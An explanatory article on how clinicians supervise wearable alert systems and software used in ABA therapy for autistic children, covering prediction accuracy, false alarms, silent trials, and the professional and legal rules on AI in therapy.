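# Clinician supervision of automated behavioural interventions for autistic children

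## Automated interventions for autistic children and the people who supervise them

Autism is a developmental condition that affects how a person communicates, relates to others and handles sights, sounds and touch. Some autistic children also hit other people, injure themselves or destroy things, and clinicians call this behaviour severe when it can cause injury. Engineers and clinicians have built automated behavioural interventions to prevent such behaviour or to teach new skills. These systems sense something about a child's state or behaviour and then prompt, alert or act. Examples include wristbands meant to warn an adult before a child hits, watches that remind the child to breathe slowly, robots that lead turn-taking games, and programs that pick the next step of a lesson.

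A clinician is still responsible for what happens to the child when an intervention is automated. She usually did not write the software, and she is elsewhere for most of the hours in which it might run. Whether she is in charge in any useful sense depends on details of the machine, the therapy and how clinics staff that therapy, which the phrase "a clinician is in the loop" leaves out.

### What ABA is and why people dispute it

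Many of these systems work inside applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a widely used therapy that changes behaviour by changing what comes before and after it. If a child gets a biscuit by screaming, he will probably scream for the next one, so an ABA programme would arrange for him to get it by asking instead. The programmes of the 1960s relied on discrete trials, short drills in which an adult gives an instruction, the child responds, and the adult rewards or corrects the response. From the 1980s, practitioners began to move the teaching into play and daily routines, according to the *Applied Behavior Analysis Toolkit* (2026) from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees public health insurance. Medicaid and its related programme for children paid about $10.1 billion for ABA in 2025, up from $1.94 billion in 2021.

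Studies have found better communication and less disruptive behaviour in some children who receive applied behaviour analysis (ABA). CMS calls ABA a critical therapy when trusted providers deliver it, but also lists the main objections to it. According to these objections, ABA focuses on visible behaviour and can miss what the child feels. It can also put society's idea of a worthwhile skill ahead of the child's own, reward compliance at the expense of autonomy, and give the practitioner too much power over the child. Autistic self-advocates have raised the concern about compliance for years. Researchers have also questioned whether intensive programmes are worth their cost.

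A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times illustrates how much practice varies between families receiving ABA. A Virginia couple recalled ABA workers telling them to turn their backs when their small son sought a hug during an outburst. A technician working under an analyst's guidance recorded blocking the boy from reaching his mother, and wrote that he took 90 minutes to calm down. Seven autism specialists told the newspaper that deliberately withholding a parent's comfort from a child in such distress was rarely appropriate. The provider's chief executive, citing privacy law, would not discuss individual cases. A Pennsylvania family in the same report moved their son from one ABA company to another, where staff let children take breaks and play, and he learned to dress himself and use more language.

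The number of therapy hours is also disputed. HealthDay (2026) reported that the federal guidance calls 40-hour therapy weeks "not a best practice", while the providers' trade body recommends 30 to 40 hours for comprehensive treatment and wants each child's clinician to set the number. Automation does not settle these disputes. If a therapy's goal is bad, prompts that always arrive on time only make the therapy more efficient at pursuing it.

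### An invented child, and what his hitting gets him

Owen, an invented eight-year-old, is the example from here on. He speaks in short sentences, attends an ABA clinic for 15 hours a week, and hits the adult beside him when they give him schoolwork.

His behaviour analyst is the certified clinician who assesses him, writes his behaviour plan and is responsible for it. She first asks what he gets from hitting, which practitioners call the function of the behaviour. *A Narrative Review on Prevention and Early Intervention of Challenging Behaviors* (2022) lists the four usual functions: attention, escape, an object the child wants, or sensation, which can include relief from boredom or anxiety.

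A functional assessment looks for the function of Owen's hitting. The analyst interviews his parents and teachers, then watches him in ordinary sessions and notes what happens just before and just after each hit. To test her guess, she can run a short experiment called a functional analysis. In one set of five-minute sessions, a member of staff puts a worksheet in front of Owen and takes it away for a moment whenever he hits. In another set, the adult gives him attention only when he hits. In the control sessions, he has toys, company and no work, whatever he does. If Owen hits in the worksheet sessions and hardly at all in the others, the function of his hitting is to get him out of work.

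Brown, Helvey and colleagues (2025) report in *Functional Analysis Decision-Making Considerations* that only a minority of practising analysts run experimental functional analyses to plan treatment, even though neither interviews nor observation alone identifies the function of a behaviour with high accuracy. Fear of injury is part of the reason. In one survey cited in the paper, 42% of behaviour analysts agreed that the procedure is inherently risky. However, the paper also cites data in which injuries were generally less frequent and less severe during the analyses than outside them.

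Automated interventions that rely on a wristband can detect a child's racing pulse but not the reason for it. Two boys can have the same racing pulse, one because he wants to stop doing a worksheet and the other because he wants an adult's attention. A short break suits the first boy but does nothing for the second, and may leave him worse off.

Owen's assessment also shows that he often pushes the paper away and starts to hum before he hits. Practitioners call a milder behaviour like this a precursor, and it gives the adult a chance to step in early. So under Owen's plan, when he pushes the paper away, staff prompt him to hand over a card that means "break" and then give him two minutes off. This gives him the break he used to get by hitting, without anyone getting hurt.

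### One alert from start to finish

A wearable sensor is meant to detect an even earlier sign, in the body. The aim is just-in-time intervention, which provides support when the person needs it and adapts to his state, instead of following a fixed timetable. With such a system, one alert about Owen would work as follows.

1. The sensor. A wristband records Owen's pulse, the electrical conductance of his skin (which rises with sweat) and the movement of his arm.
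2. The estimate. Every 15 seconds a program converts the last three minutes of signal into a number, the likelihood that he will hit someone within the next three minutes.
3. The trigger. A rule compares the number with a threshold, say 0.7. Somebody chose that threshold. A lower one would catch more episodes and raise more false alarms.
4. The message or action. The number passes 0.7 and a phone buzzes in the pocket of the adult working with Owen. In a more automated design, the tablet on the table would hide the worksheet and show the break card with no adult in between.
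5. The adult's response. She looks at Owen, who is humming, and prompts him to use the card. She might equally have seen a boy laughing at a joke, and done nothing.
6. The record. The system stores the time, the estimate and the alert. If the design is good, it also stores what the adult did and whether Owen hit anyone.

The sensing and timing in this example come from *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths* (Imbiriba, Demirkaya and colleagues, 2023). Researchers put wristbands on 70 autistic inpatients aged 5 to 19 in four US hospitals. Research staff watched for 497 hours and logged 6,665 episodes of self-injury, emotional outburst or aggression toward others. The researchers then trained programs to predict those episodes from the preceding one to three minutes of data, and the results were promising enough to justify a closer look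 at the programs' accuracy. Another eight young people could not wear the band, often because of sensitivity to touch or general non-compliance.

That study deliberately stops at the estimate. The team analysed recordings, sent no live alerts to adults, and mentioned just-in-time intervention only as a future use. Imbiriba and colleagues also left the trade-off between correct detections and false alarms to joint work with clinicians and caregivers. That trade-off corresponds to the trigger in Owen's sequence, so the research has yet to work out the part of the system that most needs a clinician's judgement.

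The diagrams that researchers draw can hide this gap. *Before the Storm* (2026), by a psychiatrist who worked on a systematic review of wrist and ankle wearables, describes a chain in which sensors collect data, models process them, alerts go out and "intervention pathways are activated". That last step does not specify who reads the alert, what the plan permits or whether anyone looks at the child first. She acknowledges that many of the studies are small and that long-term trials in everyday settings are scarce.

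### The kinds of system, and which of them are in use

Wearables that warn adults, like Owen's, are still at the research stage. *Approaches for Predicting the Occurrence of Challenging Behaviors in Individuals with Autism* (2025) describes predictors that use pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement, including one from a study of 20 young people and another from a study of five. *A Predictive Multimodal Framework to Alert Caregivers of Problem Behaviors*, a research design from 2021, ties its predictions to a form of functional analysis, which at least takes the reason for the behaviour into account. Imbiriba and colleagues used a commercially available wristband, but buying such a sensor provides only the first step of the sequence.

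Other devices address the child directly. *Using Wearables in Mental Health Care for Children and Adolescents* (Bergwerff, Buisman and colleagues, 2026) describes wearables that could detect rising stress and suggest deep breaths, music or a change of activity, and others that could help autistic children communicate through visual signals. For now these are mostly proposals or small trials. The review covers 85 studies across several childhood conditions, 54 of which measured sleep. A device that prompts the child also removes an adult from the process, because the message and the response pass only between the child and the device.

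Therapy robots are small machines, often shaped like a person or an animal, that lead a child through imitation or turn-taking games. Some schools and clinics own them, but the evidence on them comes from research trials.

Software is the most established of the four in ordinary clinics, at least in its simpler forms. Companies such as CentralReach supply ABA providers with software and data. Programs that propose the next therapeutic step are newer. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Synthesis to Clinical Assistance*, built one called ASDAgent on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. ASDAgent classifies the child's last reply and selects one of six moves: instruct, help fully, help partly, reinforce, pause, or "other". It writes the words for that move, deletes any that belong to a different move, and repeats the cycle until it selects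 a pause. A fixed rule forces a pause after every instruction so that the child isn't given several at once.

Lai and colleagues report nearly 80% agreement with human experts "in real autism intervention", based on a test using 46 transcripts of past sessions with autistic children. The program received the conversation up to a given point and produced the therapist's next turn, which the researchers compared with what the therapist had done. No child heard the program's responses during the test. The agreement figure also doesn't show whether the therapist's own choices helped, or what would have happened in the roughly one in five cases where the program chose differently.

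### Who is in the room

The adult whose phone buzzed in Owen's session is probably not his behaviour analyst. Behaviour technicians deliver most ABA therapy, often for about $20 an hour, according to the Hindustan Times. They have less training than the analysts who supervise them, who typically hold a master's degree.

The Behavior Analyst Certification Board (BACB), a US non-profit body, sets the requirements for registered technicians in the June 2026 edition of its *Registered Behavior Technician Handbook* (2026). Applicants must be at least 18, have finished high school and pass criminal-record and abuse-registry checks. They must also complete 40 hours of training over at least five days, then pass a practical competency assessment and a multiple-choice examination. New applicants must live in the United States, in Canada outside Ontario or, until the end of 2026, in Australia. These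 rules do not cover technicians elsewhere or those who work without this certificate.

A certified technician must receive supervision for at least 5% of the therapy hours she delivers each month. This supervision must include two real-time, face-to-face contacts, and the supervisor must observe her working with a client in at least one of them. The supervisor can observe by video link, although the board prefers a visit in person. The other contact can be a small-group meeting with up to ten technicians.

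Under the board's minimum, a technician who delivers 100 hours of therapy in a month needs five hours of supervision, and her supervisor need not spend all five watching her. The other 95 hours can pass without an analyst present. The percentage applies to the technician's total hours, not to each child's, so if she works with Owen and three other children, she could meet the minimum in a month when the analyst never sees her with him. The board encourages more observation than it requires, and insurers, states and employers can also ask for more.

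The technician may also not know Owen well. CentralReach estimated turnover in 2025 at between 77% and 90% among technicians and analysts who use its products, and the Virginia family saw more than ten workers in two years at one company. When the phone buzzes, an experienced technician can tell the hum Owen makes while working from the hum that comes before a hit, but someone in her first week with him has only the phone to go on.

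### Four meanings of "in the loop"

Given this staffing, a company or clinic can say truthfully that a clinician is in the loop and mean any of four arrangements.

The strictest form of supervision is confirmation, in which the analyst approves each action before it happens. The break card stays hidden until a named person decides it should appear. The analyst could not review every estimate, since one every 15 seconds makes 240 an hour, but she could review the alerts. However, a three-minute prediction window means that Owen may hit as soon as ten seconds after an alert, and an analyst who is with another family will not answer in time. In practice the technician would have to confirm instead, and the clinic should then say so, because a worker with 40 hours of training would be making the decision in place of the clinician.

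Alternatively, the analyst watches while the system runs and can stop it. Roboticists call one version of this supervised autonomy, in which the clinician sets the goals and can intervene, and the machine chooses the individual steps. Each step goes ahead unless the analyst stops it. This protects Owen only while she is watching, and under the certification board's minimum she would watch for a few hours a month.

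A pre-authorised response is an action that an analyst approves in advance for one child, with stated conditions and limits, so that it can be used when she is absent. She might write that if the estimate passes 0.7 during schoolwork, the tablet may offer Owen the break card for two minutes, at most four times an hour, and may do nothing else. This suits the way clinics run, and it means she makes her judgement when she writes the rule rather than when the tablet acts. If Owen has a fever and his pulse is high all afternoon, the rule will still operate as she wrote it.

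The supervising clinician may instead read the record on Friday. By then every break has happened, so she can correct the rule for next week but can't correct any of this week's actions. The board includes reviewing progress notes and data sheets among the activities that supervision may involve. It also cautions that watching video without real-time interaction or feedback may not count as supervision.

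## Testing whether an alert is accurate enough to act on

All four arrangements depend on how often the alert is right. If Owen's analyst writes a rule that offers him a break whenever the estimate passes 0.7, she needs to know how often he is about to hit when it does. The share of alerts that are correct is called the positive predictive value, and studies of wristbands seldom report it. They usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random moment before an episode higher than a random moment with no episode coming. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

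The AUROC doesn't depend on the alert threshold or on how rare the episodes are, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still send frequent false alerts.

### Where the figure of 0.80 comes from

Later reviews repeat an AUROC of 0.80 "three minutes before" aggression, which Imbiriba and colleagues obtained from 429 observation sessions with 70 autistic inpatients. Their programs made predictions between one and three minutes ahead. Of the episodes that staff recorded, 60% were self-injury, 31% were emotional outbursts and 9% were aggression toward others.

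The team compared three kinds of program. Logistic regression adds up weighted measurements to get a probability. A support vector machine can draw a more complicated boundary between moments that precede an episode and moments that don't, and a neural network can learn even more complicated patterns. The researchers judged logistic regression the best overall because it was the most consistent. The 0.80 is its score and, like Owen's alerts, covers any episode that starts within the next three minutes, however soon.

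Two decisions about the test matter a great deal to a clinic that wants to know what 0.80 means for a child like Owen.

A program's score can depend on how the researchers separated the training data from the test data. They first used session splits, training the program on the first 80% of every session and testing it on the last 20%, so it was tested on the same children on the same days. In a harder test, they trained it on some inpatients and tested it on others. Logistic regression then fell from 0.80 to 0.77, and the support vector machine from 0.85 to 0.82. These small losses count in the study's favour, because every child at a clinic is new to the program on the first day.

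The other decision was which data to give the program, and the losses from this one are much larger. Besides the wristband signals, the best versions took into account whether the inpatient had already had an episode and how long ago. This information came from research staff, who logged each episode on a phone as it happened. Episodes tend to come in clusters, so the fact that an inpatient hit someone a minute ago is a strong clue that he will do it again. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling* shows how seriously researchers take this clustering.

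That 2025 paper reanalyses data from the same 70 inpatients to estimate the branching factor, which is the average number of further episodes each episode sets off.

A system that needs this information requires an observer as well as a wristband. For the program to perform in Owen's classroom as it did in the study, someone would have to log every hit within seconds, all day.

The timing of the staff's records also affected the scores. When the researchers counted from the end of the last episode and excluded moments during episodes, logistic regression scored 0.73 on new inpatients at three minutes, and the support vector machine only 0.60.

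The wristband's performance by itself is harder to establish. *Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems*, a systematic review by Romani, D'Mello and colleagues (2026), reports that the program's score falls from 0.82 to 0.56, barely better than guessing, without the staff's records. The review does not name the program that scored 0.56. The 0.82 came from a support vector machine, and Imbiriba and colleagues note that logistic regression and neural networks often did better than it on sensor data alone, so logistic regression may have beaten 0.56 with only the wristband. The figure gives clinics a reason to ask for sensor-only results, but it is not the measured limit of the technology.

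### Which children, and for how long

The inpatients also differed widely, which the average does not show. One had 1,318 of the 3,983 episodes of self-injury, while the median inpatient had two. Logistic regression tended to do worse for inpatients with more episodes, whose carers presumably most want a warning. More encouragingly, the neural network detected violent episodes better than mild ones, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.72 at one minute.

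Owen hits other people, and aggression toward others was the rarest behaviour in the study. The group program, using the staff's records as well, scored 0.72 for this behaviour at three minutes when tested on inpatients who were not in its training data. The researchers also trained a separate program for each inpatient and tested it on sessions they had held back. These individual programs scored 0.74 for all the behaviours together but 0.56 for aggression toward others (unrelated to the 0.56 in the review). The lower score was probably due to too little data, since the median inpatient was aggressive toward others once.

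The accuracy also fell over time. Logistic regression had a median AUROC of 0.80 in sessions 1 to 3 and 0.64 in sessions 22 to 26. The median inpatient had only five sessions and three-quarters had seven or fewer, so the later figure comes from a handful of people who stayed in hospital for a long time. They may have been harder to predict from the start, so the drop doesn't establish that such a program becomes less accurate as a child changes. But nobody has shown that the early accuracy lasts, which matters because a child can attend an ABA clinic for years.

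### How test data leaks into training

Romani and colleagues found 13 studies, with 188 participants in total, that looked for bodily signals before severe behaviour. Eleven reported a connection, but most of those showed only an association, such as a faster average pulse before self-injury. That is far short of predicting that a particular child will hit someone within the next three minutes. Only five studies built predictive models, and three of those used data from the same 20 young people.

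Those 20 were autistic inpatients on a single unit. Goodwin and colleagues, who published the main results in 2019, tried to predict aggression toward others one minute ahead. One program for the whole group had an AUROC of 0.71, and separate programs for each person averaged 0.84. Romani and colleagues object that the same people appeared in both the training and the test data for the group program, so the 0.71 doesn't show how well it would work for someone new. A reanalysis in 2020 produced an AUROC of 0.98 with a support vector machine and 0.67 with logistic regression. The reviewers attribute the near-perfect score to overfitting, which happens when a program learns patterns in its training data that don't hold in other data.

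Data leakage, in which information from the test data is used in training, is a common cause of inflated scores. Wristband data is very prone to it because successive estimates overlap. Two estimates made 15 seconds apart, each from three minutes of signal, share 165 seconds of signal. If a researcher splits the estimates randomly between the training and test sets, many test cases will have near-copies in the training set, and the program can score well by matching them to those near-copies.

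Testing a model on people whose records were also used to train it can greatly understate its error. *Detecting Agitation Before Behavioral Escalation in Autistic Youth Through Multimodal Wearable Sensing* (2026) cites a comparison across 47 clinical studies of wearable sensors, not limited to autism. The median error was 5.6% when researchers let the same person's records appear in both the training and test data, and 13% when they kept each person's records in only one of the two.

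PreMAC, the 2021 framework that ties its predictions to a form of functional analysis, has related problems. Its designers fitted seven autistic children with a wristband and a sweatshirt containing motion sensors, filmed their faces, and tried to predict precursors. Programs trained on individual children were 98.5% accurate, and a program trained on a group was 82% accurate on a child outside that group. Romani and colleagues point out that the designers scored each sample of data as a separate case, whereas a carer needs to know whether the system catches each episode. They also suspect that the method of selecting measurements biased the result.

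### Looking for earlier and milder signs

PreMAC came from a group at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee that has consistently tried to predict distress before it becomes dangerous. Amy Weitlauf, a psychologist on the project, told Vanderbilt University Medical Center that the aim was to catch the first signs that a child might hit, so that the adult could try something different. This approach makes good clinical sense and makes data easier to collect, because nobody has to wait for a child to hurt someone.

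*Pilot study of a real-time early agitation capture technology (REACT)* (Khan, Plunk and colleagues, 2024) tested the group's next system with three children aged six to nine who had intellectual and developmental disabilities. Each child wore a wristband or ankle band, a hoodie with motion sensors and a microphone. A therapist provoked mild distress, for example by taking away a favourite toy, and relented when the child showed the signs that the family had described. The researchers used data from the first visit to train a program for each child, then tested it at the second visit.

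The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of events that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The score averaged 79% at the moment a clinician could see the agitation, 68% twenty seconds earlier and 55% thirty seconds earlier.

REACT did not alert anyone during these visits. Khan and colleagues replayed the second visit's data to the program as though it were arriving live. Their scoring was also generous, because once the program had flagged any moment in the window around a sign of agitation, they marked the rest of that window correct as well. And because the therapist was provoking the children on purpose, there were about 17 signs an hour, which made any given alert much more likely to be right.

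The 2026 Vanderbilt paper on agitation is a tougher test of the same idea. It covers 15 autistic participants aged 3 to 17 and 2,263 recorded signs of agitation. This time the researchers divided each child's sessions into blocks of time and tested the program only on blocks not used to train it. The AUROC was 0.72 at the moment of the visible sign and 0.61 thirty seconds before it. The program did better than chance for 13 of the 15 participants.

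Most of the useful signal came from the microphone. The watch's sensors alone performed near chance, so the program is unlikely to work from a wristband alone, though only seven of the children wore the device that measured pulse and sweat. The program also needs a component trained on each child, and every child in the study supplied at least 58 labelled signs. A clinic would therefore have to upset a new child dozens of times under observation before it could use the program with him.

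Work in other settings has given mixed results. Kartha, Anderson and Foster (2026), in *Prediction of Challenging Behaviors Associated with Profound Autism in a Classroom Setting*, report an AUROC of 0.78 for predictions up to ten minutes ahead in a special education classroom, the setting closest to a school day for Owen. According to the Vanderbilt paper, the classroom study had nine participants, and its result is not comparable with Vanderbilt's because the two teams defined and tested their predictions differently. *Feasibility of forecasting self-injurious behavior among autistic youth using wearable sensors* (2026) also used data from nine people, and tested each program on a person whose data had not been used to train it. Forecasts a few seconds ahead were close to chance. The median result for forecasts a minute or more ahead was better than chance, but the best combination of program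 and sensors varied from person to person.

Better software may not close the gap completely, because some severe behaviour may have no bodily warning to detect. Writing about autistic adults in *Beyond the Outburst*, Lin, Westover and colleagues (2026) estimate that roughly a quarter of self-injury continues for reasons unconnected with other people's reactions, and argue that some of it can happen without irritability. Two of the 13 studies in the systematic review measured only heart rate and found it had no consistent relation to what the children did next.

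None of these studies tested what happens when live alerts reach the adults looking after a child. The closest thing is a protocol with no results, *Development and validation of a system for the prediction of challenging behaviors* (Zwilling, Romano and colleagues, 2022). It describes a sensor shirt for autistic adults that would send a warning to a carer's phone, and a plan to try the finished system on one person for seven days. In March 2026 Romani and colleagues were still calling for field trials to find out how many false alarms carers would accept and whether the alerts changed what carers did.

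### What a school day would look like

A calculation can substitute for some of the missing evidence. The example day below uses invented figures.

Suppose Owen wears the wristband for a six-hour school day and has four episodes. At one estimate every 15 seconds, the program makes 1,440 decisions. The three-minute warning window before each episode contains 12 decisions, so if the windows don't overlap, 48 decisions should be positive and the other 1,392 negative. The base rate is therefore 3.3%.

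Suppose also that the program's AUROC is 0.80, and that its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for the moments before an episode (positive moments) and one for all the others (negative moments). The clinic sets the threshold to flag 80% of the positive moments, which gives a sensitivity of 80%. The specificity, or the share of negative moments that the program correctly leaves unflagged, is then about 64%.

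The program therefore flags about 38 of the 48 positive moments and 36% of the 1,392 negative ones, or about 506 false flags. Only 7% of the day's roughly 545 flags are correct.

The same calculation for other detectors, with the sensitivity held at 80%, gives these results:

| AUROC | Where the figure comes from | False flags in the day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | Review's sensor-only figure for new inpatients | 1,023 | 3.6% |
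| 0.73 | Logistic regression on new inpatients, counting from the end of the last episode | 682 | 5.3% |
| 0.80 | Headline result | 506 | 7.0% |
| 0.90 | Hypothetical | 231 | 14% |
| 0.95 | Hypothetical | 96 | 29% |

At 0.56, a flag is hardly more informative than picking a moment at random, which would be right 3.3% of the time. Most flags would be wrong even at 0.95, which would be a remarkable result for children not in the program's training data.

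The clinic could raise the threshold to reduce false flags, but it would then miss more positive moments. With an AUROC of 0.80, a threshold that catches half of the positive moments produces about 163 false flags, and 13% of all flags are correct. One that catches a fifth produces about 29 false flags, and about a quarter of all flags are correct. The analyst can't choose sensibly between thresholds until she knows what the adult will do in response to an alert.

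Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. On the same day, a wristband that never raised an alert would be right in 1,392 of 1,440 decisions, or 96.7% accurate. *Approaches for Predicting the Occurrence of Challenging Behaviors in Individuals with Autism* mentions a study of five autistic children in which the best program was 99% accurate. Judging whether that is impressive requires the base rate and the number of false alarms.

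### From flags to alerts

A sensible design would merge each run of adjacent flags into one alert instead of buzzing a phone 545 times a day. How much this helps depends on how the flags are spread over time. If the 506 false flags were scattered at random, merging would still leave about 320 false alerts, or more than 50 an hour. But they would probably cluster, because successive estimates share most of their data. If the average cluster lasted three minutes, there would be about 42 false alerts, or seven an hour.

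Handling seven alerts an hour is a different job for the technician from handling 50, although the AUROC is 0.80 in both cases. A clinic can't tell from the published AUROC which rate to expect. Merging alerts also does little to raise the share that are correct. If the system gave one correct alert for each of Owen's four episodes and 42 false ones, 9% of its alerts would be correct.

A clinic could go further and stop the phone from buzzing again for ten minutes after each alert, which would cap the day's total at 36. But the phone would then stay silent even if Owen became upset in the ninth minute.

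### Why results from a hospital ward do not carry over

The inpatients had 6,665 episodes in 497 hours, or about 13 an hour. Owen had four in six hours, a twentieth of that rate.

If episodes came at random 13 times an hour, one would start within the next three minutes about 49% of the time. On that ward, about 68% of the flags from the example's detector would be correct, compared with 7% in Owen's classroom, even with the same AUROC of 0.80 and the same threshold. Episodes are rarer in the classroom, so a larger share of the flags there are false.

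Even 68% is too high for most inpatients, because real episodes cluster and a few inpatients had far more than the others. The median inpatient had two episodes of self-injury, eight outbursts and one episode of aggression toward others, in a median of about four and a half hours of observation.

The setting could also change the AUROC. A child's pulse or movement can go up when he runs around the playground, laughs at a joke or has a temperature, and data recorded during a hospital routine may include few such moments for a program to train on. Imbiriba and colleagues say that larger and more varied trials, including some outside hospital, are needed to show how far their results generalise.

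### What to demand before any alert reaches staff

The analyst should ask the supplier for results from children whose data were not used in training, and from a later period than the training data, because Romani and colleagues recommend separating the data by both person and time. The supplier should state what data the program uses. If these include staff records of recent episodes, the analyst needs the results without them, unless her own staff will keep such records all day. She should also see the results for each child, how much data the sensors lost, and how many children were left out of the figures because they could not wear the sensors.

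The supplier should also compare the system with simple rules that staff can follow without it. One is to be on guard for a few minutes after any episode. Goodwin and colleagues found that adding sensor data gave better predictions than the time since the last aggression alone, so a wristband may beat this rule, but the clinic should check by how much. Another rule, already in Owen's plan, is to offer the break card when he pushes the paper away. If the phone usually buzzes after he has pushed the paper, it adds nothing for an adult who is watching him.

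The last piece of evidence is the system's accuracy with the children the clinic treats, and no supplier can provide it. To get it, the clinic needs a silent trial, in which the system runs exactly as it would in normal use but nobody sees its alerts. The trial could go as follows.

1. Before the trial starts, the analyst writes down what counts as an episode and as a precursor, the threshold, the rule for merging flags, and the results that would lead her to reject the system. They should include a maximum number of false alerts an hour and a minimum amount of warning.
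2. The child wears the sensor through ordinary days, including lunch, sport and days when he is out of sorts. The system stores each alert with its time and sends nothing to staff.
3. An observer who can't see the alerts records the time of every episode and precursor. A second person independently records a sample, as two members of staff did for a fifth of the episodes in the inpatient study.
4. The analyst compares the two records for each child. She counts the alerts per hour, the share that were correct and the share of episodes that had an alert beforehand, and she measures how long before the episode, and before the precursor, each correct alert came.

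The minimum warning time depends on what the adult has to do in that time. Romani and colleagues suggest that 10 to 30 seconds would let a carer prompt a child to ask for a break, but they add that nobody has yet shown that predictions can reliably give even that much warning.

A week is too short for such a trial. With four episodes a day, Owen would have 20 in five school days. If the system caught 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 58% to 92%, so the system could be either useful or poor. Catching 64 out of 80 over four weeks would narrow the range to about 70% to 87%. These ranges are calculated as if episodes were independent, but episodes tend to cluster, so the real uncertainty would be greater. For a child who has one episode a week, the analyst can't measure the detection rate in a trial of reasonable length, but can soon count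 the false alerts, and those may be reason enough to reject the system.

The alerts are kept silent during the test because live alerts would distort the measurement. If the phone buzzes, the technician offers Owen the break card and he doesn't hit anyone, the clinic can't tell whether she prevented an episode or responded to a false alarm. Staff who know about an alert may also watch more closely for episodes and record more of them. The clinic can therefore measure accuracy cleanly only before anyone starts acting on the alerts.

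A pass should apply only to the child, setting and software version tested, and to the response the analyst planned. If Owen changes school or medication, or the supplier retrains the program, she should run at least a short silent trial again. The response matters as much as the rest, since Romani and colleagues warn that an alert could lead an adult to restrain a child. A false alert that leads to an unneeded two-minute break makes Owen miss a little schoolwork. An analyst might reasonably accept several such breaks a day, but she could not accept the same error rate for any response that involved holding him.

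## What law and professional codes require of the supervising clinician

A wristband that passes its silent trial could still be unlawful to use, or lawful only if a particular person approves what it does. Owen's analyst has to settle this before any alert goes live. Suppose she wants him to wear the band in his classroom, where it will report distress to the technician's phone, and where a later version will put the break card on his tablet without waiting for an adult. Few rules were written for such a system. Most of those that might apply cover other subjects, such as counselling chatbots, software that drafts treatment plans, or restraint in hospitals.

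### Professional codes and guidelines

The analyst's certification requires her to follow the certification board's *Ethics Code for Behavior Analysts*. The code has no section on AI, but CASP's *Practice Parameters for Artificial Intelligence Use in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2025) points out that it governs all her certified work, including her use of software. The code allows restrictive or punishment-based procedures only after less intrusive ones have failed, or when the treatment team judges that the risk of harm to the client outweighs the risk of the procedure. Technicians have their own code. The board can discipline the people it certifies, but it has no power over the company that supplies the wristband or a classroom teacher who picks up the phone.

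The Council of Autism Service Providers (CASP) is a US trade body for companies that provide applied behaviour analysis (ABA). Its parameters mostly cover how a company should choose, introduce, check and retire AI, and most of the examples are paperwork, such as session notes and treatment goals. Under the parameters, AI should support clinical work and not replace it. The company should be ready to tell families how much it uses AI and what the risks are, and should offer an alternative without AI where it can.

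The parameters contain almost nothing about actions that a program triggers during a session, and they don't establish whether a tablet may act on its own. The closest passage is a glossary entry on machine learning, which gives the example of predicting when a child might engage in challenging behaviour but doesn't specify who should receive the prediction or what they may do about it. Elsewhere, CASP mentions software that sends reports straight to patients without human review, and it neither recommends this nor rules it out.

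When CASP wrote the parameters, most insurers' ABA policies did not mention AI, and it advises clinics not to assume that an insurer will pay for every use of AI. Under one policy it quotes, the technician is expected to collect the data and the behaviour analyst to analyse it. If a program does the analysis, the clinic should tell the insurer.

A working group of behaviour analysts and AI specialists, the AI Consortium for ABA (AIC-ABA), has published stricter guidelines. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Behavior Analysis* (2025, revised December 2025) makes the analyst accountable for everything that results from her use of AI, including work her supervisees produce with it. The guidelines set extra conditions for "high stakes" uses, meaning those with significant and often irreversible effects on someone's health, safety or well-being. The examples include predictive analytics that guide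 interventions, so Owen's wristband qualifies.

For a high-stakes system, the analyst should obtain informed consent and explain which groups the training data under-represents. For example, the analyst should tell Owen's parents if the program was trained only on data from hospital inpatients. Before anyone uses the system, the clinic should put in writing what developers, users and support staff are each responsible for. The analyst also needs a procedure for pausing the system if a safety concern arises. The consortium recommends an AI ethics committee, which could approve high-stakes uses.

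Its central instruction is that the analyst should treat an AI output as a starting point, then review and modify it for the client. That works for a draft treatment goal, which can wait until she has time to read it. But an alert is too urgent to hold for review, so she can only review the rule that produced it.

The consortium acknowledges that it has no authority over analysts or organisations, so its guidelines bind an analyst only if her employer, licensing board or insurer has adopted them. One of the five members of its steering committee works on AI governance at the software company CentralReach. The guidelines are nonetheless more demanding than CASP's.

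### Whether Illinois treats ABA as therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in 2025, is one of the strictest laws on AI in therapy. A licensed professional may not allow AI to make independent therapeutic decisions, interact with clients in therapeutic communication, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may generate recommendations and treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

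Human approval makes the recommendations and plans lawful, but the ban on therapeutic communication has no exception for messages a clinician has approved. The definition of therapeutic communication includes non-verbal interaction intended to address a behavioural health concern, so showing a break card on Owen's tablet could be illegal even if his analyst had approved that exact response in advance.

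A program that reports "distress" is detecting an emotion, although its message to the technician's phone is not communication with Owen. If the same program reported a 70% likelihood that he will hit someone, the supplier could argue that it was predicting behaviour rather than detecting a state of mind, even though the sensors, the calculations and the effect on Owen would be identical. A law that depends on this distinction gives suppliers a reason to relabel the output without changing the system.

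This matters to Owen's analyst only if the act applies to her, which is uncertain. The act lists the professionals it binds, including psychologists, social workers, counsellors and music therapists. The list does not name behaviour analysts, but it also covers any other professional, except a physician, whom the state authorises to provide therapy or psychotherapy services.

The best argument that she is exempt comes from the state's licensing law for behaviour analysts. The Illinois General Assembly's *225 ILCS 6/10* excludes psychotherapy and counselling from its definition of the practice of ABA. But the AI act defines therapy by its purpose, as a service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. A plan to stop a boy from hitting people fits that definition fairly well.

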